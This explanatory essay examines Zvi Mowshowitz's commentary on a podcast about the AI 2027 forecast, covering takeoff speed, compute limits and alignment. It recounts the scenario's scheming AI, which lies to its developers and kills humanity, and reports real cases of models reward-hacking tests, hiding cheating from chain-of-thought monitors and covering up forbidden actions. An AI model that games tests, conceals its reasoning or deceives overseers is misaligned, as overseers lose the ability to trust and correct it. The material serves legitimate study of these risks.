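# Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Dwarkesh Patel's AI 2027 podcast

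## What did Mowshowitz write, and what was he responding to?

*AI 2027: Dwarkesh's Podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander* is an April 2025 blog post by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He goes point by point through a three-hour interview about *AI 2027*, a month-by-month forecast of AI progress, and adds his comments beneath each point. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the forecast on 3 April, and the interview came out with it. Mowshowitz published his post within days on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long been interested in the dangers of advanced AI.

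Mowshowitz writes mostly about new developments in AI. Before that he played the card game *Magic: The Gathering* professionally, entering its Hall of Fame, and ran MetaMed, a medical research firm that shut down in 2015. Dwarkesh Patel hosts the *Dwarkesh Podcast*. By his own account he came to this interview a sceptic, and he raises objections through much of it. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. When he resigned, he risked losing millions of dollars of equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He now runs the AI Futures Project, the small Berkeley nonprofit that produced AI 2027. Scott Alexander is the pen name of a San Francisco Bay Area psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, formerly Slate Star Codex. He joined the forecasters to turn their material into readable prose. Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean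 also share the byline.

### The scenario

Kokotajlo had tried this once before, in August 2021, when he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year sketch of where AI was going. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping US chip export controls. He had meant to carry the story through to the end, but when he reached 2027 the AIs in it were starting to automate AI research and he could no longer tell what would follow, so he deleted the last chapter. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast* episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Alexander said that Kokotajlo had got the earlier forecast "almost exactly right", and Kokotajlo answered that this was hyping it up a little too much. Mowshowitz's view is closer to Alexander's. He calls the forecast "remarkably accurate given the difficulty level".

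*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 OpenBrain and its rivals sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. OpenBrain concentrates on models that can help with AI research, and by early 2026 its model Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. Algorithmic progress is the part of AI improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. *AI 2027* tracks its pace with a "progress multiplier", the number of months of algorithmic progress at the old pace that a company makes in one month with AI help. The multiplier is 1.5 at this point in the story.

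In March 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-3 reaches the scenario's first milestone, the superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. Agent-3 still lacks research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning the most from each. But with coding automated, the company can quickly build training exercises for the skills its models lack, and by late summer it has automated the research as well. AIs are now developing better AIs, a feedback loop that people in the field call an intelligence explosion. In the story, it ends in December 2027 with superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

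The first of two problems is a race with China. China is short of chips, so in mid-2026 its government pools the country's AI research around one company, DeepCent. In February 2027, its spies steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of Agent-2. From then on, everyone at OpenBrain and in the White House knows that they could lose the lead by pausing.

The other is a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. OpenBrain has a model spec, a written statement of how its AI is meant to behave, and trains its models to follow it. According to *AI 2027*, the company has no way to check whether this training worked. Most of the models' training rewards success at hard tasks, and only a small part rewards honesty. So Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up its failures, and its successor, Agent-4, has different goals from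 OpenBrain's and will scheme to achieve them. Earlier models wrote out their reasoning in English, a "chain of thought" that people could read. The engineers can't easily see what is happening in Agent-3 and Agent-4 because these models reason in long strings of numbers, which carry far more information but which nobody can read directly.

The company gets a warning that it could explain away. Kokotajlo's example in the interview is lie detectors that go off a lot but might be giving false positives. In the written version, researchers also find that the AI has been lying to them about research into reading its internals, which would have exposed it if they had finished. Word leaks out, and there is a public outcry. The story splits at this point, with China a few months behind.

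In one ending, OpenBrain rolls back to an earlier model that is weaker and easier to control, then builds new AIs that reason in readable text so that its staff can catch misalignment as it appears. This delays OpenBrain by a couple of months, but it works. The resulting superintelligence obeys a small committee of company leaders and government officials, who happen to use their power largely for the good of the world. In the other ending, OpenBrain patches the model until the warning signs go away and continues. The AI appears loyal, the government deploys it everywhere, and it directs factories to build robots. Once there are enough robots, it kills all humans with a bioweapon. The authors wrote this second ending first and added the other because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful one. Mowshowitz points out, as the scenario's authors do, that it takes some luck for a single pause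 and rollback to be enough.

Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz both place the decision in "mid-2027", which is a little imprecise because Agent-4 does not appear in the written scenario until September.

### How firmly the authors held it

Alexander told Patel at the start that "the median outcome for a forecast like this is being totally humiliated". Kokotajlo described the scenario as "sort of like our median guess", with room for error on both sides. Alexander gave about a 20% chance to events moving as fast as they do in the story. He said that the speed was Kokotajlo's estimate, not his own median, and that he was defending it against people who rule it out altogether. Mowshowitz records the 20% in a single line, without comment. In his introduction he calls the scenario "a baseline or median".

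The word "median" caused trouble later. In *AI 2027* it applies to the pace of events during 2027, when AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks. The authors called that pace roughly their median guess and thought the actual pace could be up to about five times slower or faster. Their forecast of when this period would begin was separate. In November 2025 they added a note to the site saying that 2027 had been their *modal* year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across the board) and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Someone who sees a decent chance of AGI soon and a long tail of later possibilities will have a mode well before the median. Lifland's median for the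 superhuman coder, for instance, was 2030, three years after it arrives in the story.

The details are even less certain. Lifland said on AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had to fill in many specifics that it thought were individually unlikely. His example was the goals that the AI ends up with, and he recalled that the team had given the version it wrote down perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Any concrete story includes unlikely details like these, so a wrong one counts for little against the forecast. It is fairer to judge the forecast on its speed and start date. Readers who took the title as the team's even-odds prediction of the start date were mistaken, though understandably so.

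### How the post works

Alexander reported that Patel questioned his two guests for eight hours and then edited the interview down to three. Mowshowitz condenses it much further. Each of his main bullet points opens with a timestamp from the YouTube version and describes what the speakers said, and the notes underneath are his commentary. He uses the same layout for other interviews, and explains in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that words in quotation marks are direct quotes and that readers should take everything else as paraphrase.

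A short exchange near the beginning shows how much he leaves out. Patel asks whether AI will have mastered using a computer by the end of 2025. Kokotajlo expects the basic mouse-click errors to be gone. He mentions Claude Plays Pokémon, a public experiment in which an AI model plays a video game and sometimes mistakes its own character for someone else's. Patel then asks about organising a happy hour at his office, perhaps half an hour's work for a person. Kokotajlo thinks that by December there will be a system that can "kind of do that, but unreliably", and that its blunders will go viral on Twitter. Alexander explains why the team had not spent much time on such questions. They think coding will start the intelligence explosion, so they care about when AI can speed up AI researchers, and they expect the faster research to give AI the remaining human skills.

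The exchange takes roughly 360 words in the *Dwarkesh Podcast* transcript, and Mowshowitz summarizes it in four sentences. He keeps all of Kokotajlo's prediction, which is that agents will stop making silly clicking errors but won't work independently for long stretches, and that a party-planning agent will exist but make mistakes. He leaves out the Pokémon game, which is no loss, and reduces Alexander's contribution to the remark that this kind of question "wasn't their focus", omitting Alexander's name and reason. The reason matters because it explains why the whole scenario is built around programmers. In a comment below the summary, Mowshowitz finds the prediction reasonable and says that he is probably a bit more optimistic about agents in the near term, "but only a bit, I've been disappointed so far."

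The post's summaries are fair and quick, but readers who want to know why a speaker believes something will sometimes need the transcript. The summaries also contain at least one clear error. Patel, arguing that a shortage of researchers is not what holds AI back, says that friends at the AI companies put the core group working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, at "maybe 20 to 30 people". Mowshowitz writes that the core teams "are only 20-30 teams", which omits the small number of people that Patel's point depends on.

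Mowshowitz also doesn't keep summary and opinion quite as separate as the layout suggests. While describing an exchange about biology, he remarks that he is confused why one of Patel's points is relevant, and in another summary he writes that Kokotajlo "correctly points out" something. A timestamp at the start of a paragraph is a good sign that the views in it belong to the speakers, but adverbs such as "correctly" may be Mowshowitz's own.

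### His ties to the project, and what he left out

Mowshowitz says in his opening paragraphs that he had some prior involvement with *AI 2027*. He had played the wargame version, in which participants act out the scenario as companies and governments. He had also reviewed the website before publication and sent minor notes. Neither made him an insider, since the authors ran about 25 such exercises and took feedback from over a hundred people.

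The third tie is closer, because Mowshowitz ranked Kokotajlo's project first among all the charities in his round as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He writes that he would do it again. The fund gives away money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors. According to Mowshowitz's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, recommenders judge how well a donation to each applicant would serve Tallinn's charitable goals, and their judgements help decide where millions of dollars go. A fourth tie came afterwards, when *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, by the AI Futures Project, listed Mowshowitz as a possible judge of a bet between the researcher Jan Kulveit and the team. Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, and the judges are to decide the bet as of April 2028.

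Mowshowitz is a supporter, so a reader can discount his claim that the research behind the scenario blows "everything out of the water". His comments on particular arguments are more useful because he gives reasons that anyone can check. They are also less deferential than his ties might suggest. On several points he complains that Kokotajlo and Alexander conceded too much to Patel.

Mowshowitz does not summarize the scenario in full, and he encourages people to read it and make up their own minds. His commentary stops when the conversation turns to other topics, with only a line on Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI and nothing on Alexander's advice about blogging. He covered other people's reactions in a second post the next day, *AI 2027: Responses*, which starts with Kevin Roose's article in *The New York Times*. He declined, "for bandwidth reasons", to lay out all his own disagreements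 with the scenario, and said he might write a third post to do so. He does not seem to have written it. Readers have to piece together his disagreements from his comments on the interview, which are mostly replies to what Patel asked.

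## Does he think AI could speed up research and industry that fast?

Mowshowitz thinks it could, though probably later than in the scenario. He agrees with Kokotajlo and Alexander on almost everything about how an intelligence explosion would work.

### The multipliers

Kokotajlo forecasts three milestones in the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he guessed that algorithmic progress would be about 5x faster with a superhuman coder, about 25x faster with an AI that could run the whole research process as well as the best people, and hundreds of times faster, or perhaps 1,000, with a superintelligent researcher. The team estimated how much work lay between milestones, then shortened the time to account for the speed-up already reached. Alexander suggested thinking of it as a forecast for 2070 or 2100 in which the last 50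 to 70 years all happen in 2027 and 2028.

The multipliers apply only to algorithms. AI also improves because companies buy more chips, and better coders don't make the chips arrive sooner. Patel asked how much faster AI would have advanced since 2017 if superhuman coders had existed then. Kokotajlo answered 5x for algorithms but only 2.5x overall.

He gave no formula, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose overall progress is a weighted average of progress in algorithms and growth in computing power, with a weight of 37.5% on algorithms. If progress in algorithms becomes 5x as fast and computing power grows at its usual rate, the overall speed is 0.375 × 5 + 0.625 × 1 = 2.5x. Because the two inputs add, faster progress in algorithms helps however slowly the chips arrive. Now suppose instead that researchers must wait for the chips to run each experiment before designing the next.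 If waiting takes up 62.5% of the time, doing everything else five times as fast makes the overall speed 1 ÷ (0.375 ÷ 5 + 0.625) = 1.43x.

| Speed-up of the work AI can do | Overall, if the inputs add | Overall, if the steps follow in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 2.5x | 1.43x |
| 25x | 10x | 1.56x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.6x |

The same arithmetic applies within algorithmic research, which also needs chips for its experiments. If most of the time in that research is spent waiting for experiments, even the 25x speedup for algorithms is out of reach.

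### Is compute the real limit?

Patel suspected that it was. If a shortage of researchers were holding AI companies back, he argued, Google would move all its best people onto training models and OpenAI would hire every Harvard maths PhD. Instead they leave the core work to a few dozen people. He added that although one Napoleon was supposedly worth 40,000 soldiers, ten weren't worth 400,000.

Kokotajlo agreed with most of this. His 25x figure already assumes "massive diminishing returns" to having more minds. Faster thinking also stops helping after a while, and by mid-2027 in the story only research taste and compute still matter. The argument therefore depends on AIs that learn more from each hour of computing. The forecasters concede this in their written research, in a passage quoted by *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research taste in language models. They write that without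 choosing experiments better, "we'd hit sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks".

Mowshowitz finds Kokotajlo convincing here and calls broad scepticism "a rather bizarre position to take". He argues that the best people will get far more done when they manage armies of fast, clever agents. But Patel had already allowed for those armies. The answer to his objection is taste, which Mowshowitz doesn't mention at this point. Elsewhere in the post, he bets that developers could solve the taste problem sooner than they do in the scenario if they concentrated on it.

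*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) now offers some evidence on this question. It had AI models design experiments for eight AI research tasks, while a second AI, kept the same throughout, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

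This supports Kokotajlo's argument, with some reservations. The tasks are small and easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though with so few tasks that could be chance. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new idea, but neither did any of the experts', so the test provides little evidence about whether models or experts would have one first.

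*TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. Anthropic tested something closer to that by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Its Fable 5 model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and about 77% for other human researchers.

Delays matter more than the forecasters had assumed. Until mid-2026, their model left out the time it takes to retrain an AI so that it benefits from a better algorithm. The AI Futures Project added this delay in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of its forecasters now also gives a 25% chance that other such delays would make the step from automated coding to AI that outdoes top experts take at least six months. The truth seems to lie between the two columns of the table, because better taste gets more out of each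 experiment but doesn't remove the wait for results.

### Could a million AIs work together?

Patel granted that the AIs would all share the same goals, but doubted that they would know how to run an organisation of a million copies. People on the savannah 200,000 years ago were already clever, he said, but they couldn't have come up with the joint-stock company. Alexander replied that companies would train their AIs to cooperate, and that it can't be very hard to run a business with a hundred identical twins who have never betrayed you. The scenario allows six to eight months for the AIs to learn to organise themselves, and Patel thought five years more likely. Kokotajlo pointed out that at 50 times human speed, five years would give the AIs 250 years of experience, though he accepted that it might take 18 months.

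Mowshowitz wouldn't have accepted even that. He writes that once the AIs share goals and can be copied freely, the reasons coordination is so hard "are basically all gone". At worst they can copy human institutions, and he expects them to do much better.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post found a gap in this. If the AIs learn on the job, as Kokotajlo says they do, each of 100,000 agents will eventually know different things. Copying one agent over another would erase whatever the second had learned, so the agents would still have to write reports and read each other's, much as people do. The commenter also recalled that NASA lost a Mars probe because of a mix-up between metric and imperial units, although everyone involved wanted the same thing.

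These replies don't restore Patel's five years, but they do suggest that "easy" is the wrong word. Kokotajlo's 250 years also overstate how much the AIs could do, because an agent that thinks 50 times faster than a person waits just as long for a training run to finish. The AIs would have only five years of large experiments to draw on in their 250 years of discussion.

### Tinkering and culture

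Patel was just as sceptical that superintelligence could rapidly advance the rest of technology. He argued that inventors often tinker with things before anyone understands them, as with the steam engine, which came before the theory of thermodynamics. Kokotajlo answered that small AI start-ups with a clear plan have repeatedly beaten giant companies that ran more experiments, which shouldn't happen if progress is mostly luck. Alexander added that lucky discoveries tend to come to experts already working on something related.

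*You can't skip exploration*, an essay on what research requires, says that how much researchers learn depends on how many experiments they run, how much they get out of each, and how well they explore. A superintelligence could improve all three. It would still have to tinker, but it wouldn't be limited to the human pace. Mowshowitz similarly says that an AI that is better at everything is also better at tinkering.

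Mowshowitz was less patient when Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people owe their success more to knowledge built up over generations than to raw intelligence. European explorers, for example, could starve in Australia surrounded by food. Alexander replied that the locals had a 50,000-year head start, and that a team of plant scientists could work out what was safe to eat much faster. Mowshowitz thinks this reply is good enough but gives "more ground than needed". Patel's argument feels to him like "intelligence denialism, straight up". In his view, people relied on culture because they weren't clever or long-lived enough to do without it. That may be true, but Alexander only has to show that AIs would accumulate knowledge faster than people did, and his example of the plant scientists makes that easy to believe.

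Patel's biology example, whose relevance puzzled Mowshowitz, is better. Suppose someone in the 1960s had asked a million superintelligences to cure cancer, and the cure depended on simulating a cell. They would have needed several generations of chip factories, each building on the last, before they could make modern chips. Alexander said that there may be more than one way to cure cancer. But the example is relevant because its steps have to happen in order, like those in the right-hand column of the table. Greater intelligence may find a shorter route or take each step faster, but nobody knows how much time that would save.

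### One year or ten?

In the scenario, superintelligences make a million robots a month within about a year of setting out to do so. Alexander cited the Second World War as a precedent, when the United States converted car factories to make bombers. It took about three years from the decision to reach a rate of one bomber an hour, and he called the process "a comedy of errors". The team guessed that it could go three times faster with superintelligent managers and an arms race to clear away the red tape.

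Kokotajlo then asked Patel when robots and automated factories could keep themselves going if every human died, assuming superintelligence in early 2028 and a president keen to use it. Patel said perhaps 2040. "Ten years, basically, instead of one year," Kokotajlo replied, and he concluded that they agreed on the core model. In a sense they did, since both expect AIs to learn by building things in the real world. But in the scenario's bad ending, the AIs need people until the robots and factories can sustain themselves, so Patel's timeline would give people nine more years to notice that something is wrong.

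Mowshowitz calls it "so bizarre" not to be very bullish on robots once superintelligence exists, even if things go slower. This view is compatible with almost any date between Kokotajlo's and Patel's.

His readers objected more strongly about the physical limits. One who works in infrastructure thought 2040 was much more plausible, though still terrifyingly close. Others pointed out that a chip takes months to pass through a factory even when nothing goes wrong, and that even the fastest programme of building gas power plants would take a few years. One added that a new grid connection takes longer than the time left before the scenario's turning point. Superintelligence can't speed up that connection, because the companies need the electricity to build superintelligence. Another reader replied that the scenario uses standard projections for chips and doesn't rely on new chip factories. That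 is a fair answer for the period before superintelligence, but it doesn't explain how the robots could be built so quickly.

Alexander conceded that without an arms race the AIs might wait in their data centres for permission to build. Mowshowitz thinks the money alone would be enough, since anyone who held back would lose out to someone who didn't. A reader disagreed, noting that governments built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads during the Cold War despite massive opposition, while similar opposition more or less killed civilian nuclear power. Alexander's view seems sounder on this point.

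### The missing discoveries

Patel also raised a simpler doubt, asking why AI models that had memorised nearly everything people have written down hadn't made a single new discovery. As an example, he described how someone found a migraine treatment by noticing that magnesium deficiency resembles what happens in the brain during a migraine. Kokotajlo replied that hardly anyone had built systems to look for such connections or trained a model to find them. Mowshowitz called Patel's question "a very good question" but gave the same explanation as Kokotajlo. He wrote that developers who wanted discoveries badly enough would have a list of things to try, and that they had tried none of them.

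He was largely right. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, quotes Patel's question to show how recently such results were missing. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. Disclosures for OpenSSL, an encryption library, rose from 6 to 39 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of those. In mathematics, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was on a well-known 1998 list of problems for the next century. AI also helped settle one of mathematician Ben Green's 100 open problems and half of another.

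METR suggests that the change may have come from training models directly on problems with checkable answers, which is close to what Kokotajlo said was missing. It also thinks the flood of security flaws might just reflect how much people have spent looking for them. Both explanations fit "we haven't tried". Patel's migraine example is different because checking a medical idea takes a trial, and the successes so far are mostly in fields where answers are easy to check.

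METR's findings give less support to the idea of an intelligence explosion. It also tracked seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI had contributed to two of the seven, but none had clearly sped up by August 2026. This work is closer than pure mathematics to what the scenario's AIs do. METR says the AI companies may be making faster progress in private, but the public record doesn't yet show the acceleration that the multipliers imply.

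### When would it start?

In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the team's method for dating the superhuman coder, which Mowshowitz went through in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025). The simpler of the team's two methods starts from METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR had found that this length was doubling at a steady rate. The team thought the doubling would speed up for two separate reasons. AI would start to help with AI research, and doublings would get easier because an agent that can keep a project going for a year has already solved most of what it needs to keep one going for two years.

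For the second effect, the team assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. Mowshowitz defended the general idea and wasn't bothered that the formula eventually gives absurd answers, writing that nonsense is "an acceptable failure mode" if a model runs into a singularity.

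Mowshowitz agreed that the team should have treated essentially every number in the model as uncertain, including the 10%. He also accepted that the model, run backwards, implied that algorithmic progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters put the figure at 3% to 30%. He said that part needed reworking, and that people should be more sceptical about how much AI speeds up research before it can do the whole job. But he argued that titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics, when the real alternative was having no explicit forecast, and that the criticisms changed only the predicted dates. He guessed that progress would be slower than the team expected. He called 2027 "totally plausible" for the superhuman coder, but his own median was "substantially longer".

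The forecasters have since moved their dates later, then earlier. Lifland recalled on AXRP that the scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but by June 2025 Kokotajlo had moved to 2028. He later moved to late 2029 for a slightly easier milestone, when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought that forecast back to mid-2028, and the mid-2026 update made it slightly earlier again. The team now estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

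It also estimates the date in a simpler way. Kokotajlo thinks that AI currently makes programmers about twice as fast, that the gain beyond normal speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone requires a factor of 20. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2028. The starting point is uncertain. A METR study found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 would add a year, and starting from 4 would subtract about eight months.

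Mowshowitz had been slightly more hopeful than Kokotajlo about agents in 2025, and by the end of the year he turned out to be right about coding. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the models of November 2025 felt like "an inflection point", after which many harder coding problems became possible. Progress in research has been less even. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November 2026, measures how much its agents help its own researchers. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They do well at monitoring training runs but fail 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, four months after those figures came out, so Mowshowitz's later date looks more likely.

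## Why does he doubt that AI will turn out aligned by default?

Even a very fast takeoff might go well if the AI were aligned. Mowshowitz thinks that today's models behave tolerably because they are still weak, and that the training that makes them stronger also gives them worse motives. Kokotajlo is also pessimistic, and puts his p(doom), the estimated chance that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, at about 70%. Alexander's is about 20%, the lowest on the team.

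Mowshowitz gives no figure in the post. Later in 2025, in an interview with Nathan Labenz for The Cognitive Revolution, *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, he said that his figure was still about 0.7 and that nobody could justify a second digit.

Kokotajlo's 70% and Alexander's 20% may differ partly because they count different outcomes. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Alexander said his 20% excludes futures in which people survive under an oligarchy. Kokotajlo explained his 70% by listing everything that has to go right, including a deal among powerful people to share control.

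Alexander is also open to "alignment by default", the possibility that ordinary training produces aligned AI. Companies reward AIs for succeeding at tasks, which encourages them to seek power, and then train them not to seek it in particular ways. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI learns to seek power and hide that it is doing so. Alexander thinks it might instead learn both lessons "in the right combination". He also thinks AIs might solve alignment for people before people lose control of them. Even misaligned AIs would work on the problem, because they would want their successors to share their goals.

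Mowshowitz replies that he is "reasonably close" to certain that alignment by default won't happen, and that Alexander is "basically on the hopium", slang for false hope. He grants only Alexander's last point, that AIs will have reasons of their own to work on alignment. But that doesn't help people much, because a misaligned AI that solved alignment would pass on its own goals, and it would have good reason to keep the method secret, as Alexander acknowledged.

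Mowshowitz's own best hope is similar to Alexander's, and they disagree more about the odds than about the plan. He told Labenz that people had warned for decades against having AI do "your AI alignment homework", but that there is no longer time for anything else. He would like developers to build AIs that want to become more virtuous and that help people work out what they would want on reflection. He argued that merely preserving good behaviour from one generation of AI to the next would fail, because every copy loses something.

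Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, also expects that if people survive without a pause, it will be because someone asked a successor to today's models to solve alignment. He is encouraged by AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. A computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable way to check an AI's motives.

### Understanding people and caring what they want

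Patel thought GPT-4 had already refuted one of the main fears about AI, because it understands ordinary requests with common sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, had asked how people could tell an AI what they wanted without it disastrously misunderstanding them. In Patel's version, which he admitted he was mangling, someone asks for a strawberry and the AI turns the universe into paper clips.

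Alexander agreed that language models had surprised alignment researchers and had made him more hopeful. Kokotajlo said that in 2015 he had expected developers to train an AI to win at every video game they could find before teaching it English. That would have been frightening, because an agent that already wanted to win would learn to say whatever earned it rewards.

Mowshowitz accepts that this was a pleasant surprise, but he is "rather tired of this being treated as some huge gotcha". He thinks a loose grasp of what people mean is good enough only while AI is weak. Today's models don't pursue any goal very hard, so small errors in the goal do little damage, but the same errors will do more damage in more capable models. People will also want agents that do exactly what they ask, which will give developers reason to train away some of the common sense. And as AI changes the world, it will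 face situations so strange that common sense is no longer a good guide.

He is right that a slightly wrong goal does more harm when a stronger system pursues it. But a stronger system should also be better at working out what people meant, and he doesn't explain why the harm would grow faster than that ability. His point about literal obedience is less convincing. Instructions for a month-long project leave far more unsaid than a quick question does, so following them takes more common sense.

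Unfamiliar situations are a more serious problem. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who calls generalisation "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment". He writes that as machines get smarter, they face environments less and less like their training, and the values they learned may not carry over.

Pachocki is writing about values, whereas Patel's example was about understanding. An AI could know exactly what people mean and have no motive to do it, just as a con artist can understand what his victim wants without caring about it. GPT-4's common sense is therefore weak evidence about whether its successors will be aligned.

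Yudkowsky's own writing is mostly about motives. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, lists as a key point that superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". None of its key points is that superintelligence will misunderstand people. Yudkowsky's institute first published the piece two months before the interview. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), he and Nate Soares argue that nobody can predict "which exact motivations and preferences develop inside the AI". They consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly.

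Mowshowitz is right that Patel's example misses Yudkowsky's main argument, but his paraphrase of that argument is slightly inaccurate. He imagines Yudkowsky saying that a powerful AI would faithfully follow the spirit of a request and kill everyone anyway because the request was subtly wrong. In the book, the AI may never adopt the request as its goal. Mowshowitz says that Yudkowsky can correct him.

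Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, quote those passages from the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* and object that no evidence could count against them. They say Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or predict that they would be easy to make friendly, yet maintain that their theory fitted the facts all along. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They also reject the book's analogy between training and evolution, writing that "you do get what you train for." They think training is closer to how a child learns the values of its culture, because it adjusts every connection in the network directly, while evolution can only change genes.

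The charge of unfalsifiability partly applies to Mowshowitz too. He acknowledged to Labenz that it could look like "a cheat" for people worried about AI to treat every unforeseen harm as one they had foreseen. But in the same conversation he made a falsifiable prediction. He said that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, makes models less aligned, and that they would become even less aligned as companies used more of it, unless someone addressed the problem.

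Barnett and colleagues' reply is also less reassuring than they intend, because if you get what you train for, you have to be sure you aren't training for the wrong thing.

### How rewarding success teaches cheating

Alexander worried that an AI could fail either because it is too stupid to understand its training or because it perfectly understands bad training. Greater intelligence fixes only the first problem. Suppose the people paid to rate a model's answers give high marks to those that cite sources, without checking that the sources exist. The model will learn to make sources up, and making it smarter won't stop this.

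He expects this to get worse with agents. Companies reward them for finishing tasks quickly and successfully, and cheating often helps. Then, for perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the training, the companies punish lying and cheating. The result could be like a start-up founder who follows regulations to stay out of jail but mainly wants the company to succeed. In the scenario, the AIs become clearer about their goals as they get smarter, until they want only success and pretend to be moral while people are watching.

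Mowshowitz calls this "a pretty good example of a failure case" and a great choice for the story, but neither he nor the team calls it the likely outcome.

There is now plenty of evidence that AI models cheat. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that pursue "apparent task success", probably because of poor reinforcement learning. In a list quoted by Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares mention that Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. On The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz described one trick, in which a model that has to pass a test adds a line of code that reports success.

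Tricks that crude are easy to catch, but Mowshowitz expects a capable enough model to cheat exactly when it knows nobody will find out. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study that placed models in fictional dilemmas, already showed a hint of this. A model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test.

Models sometimes hide what they are doing. Patel brought up an OpenAI experiment in which models often announced in their chain of thought that they were going to cheat. When researchers trained them not to say so, they kept cheating without announcing it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without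 writing out its reasoning, so people who read the written reasoning may miss more.

There is less evidence for the last step in Alexander's story, where the AI settles on a single goal and hides it. Today's models resemble Alexander's founder more than his schemer. Redwood Research finds "a kludge of motivations" and no sign of intentional sabotage, though it thinks even these motivations would eventually be catastrophic if nobody fixed them.

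### How far does better training carry over?

*Alignment by default* can also mean something more modest than Alexander's version. *Monday AI Radar 22*, an April 2026 newsletter, summarises Harry Law's argument that language models learn from so much human writing that they are predisposed to understand and pursue human values. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* makes the stronger claim that aligning AI with its developers' intentions is "basically happening" already, and describes current models as "really nice and somewhat naive".

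The dispute is over whether future models will turn out as well as current ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Mowshowitz told Labenz that people had been lucky, and that models had turned out reasonably friendly "by accident".

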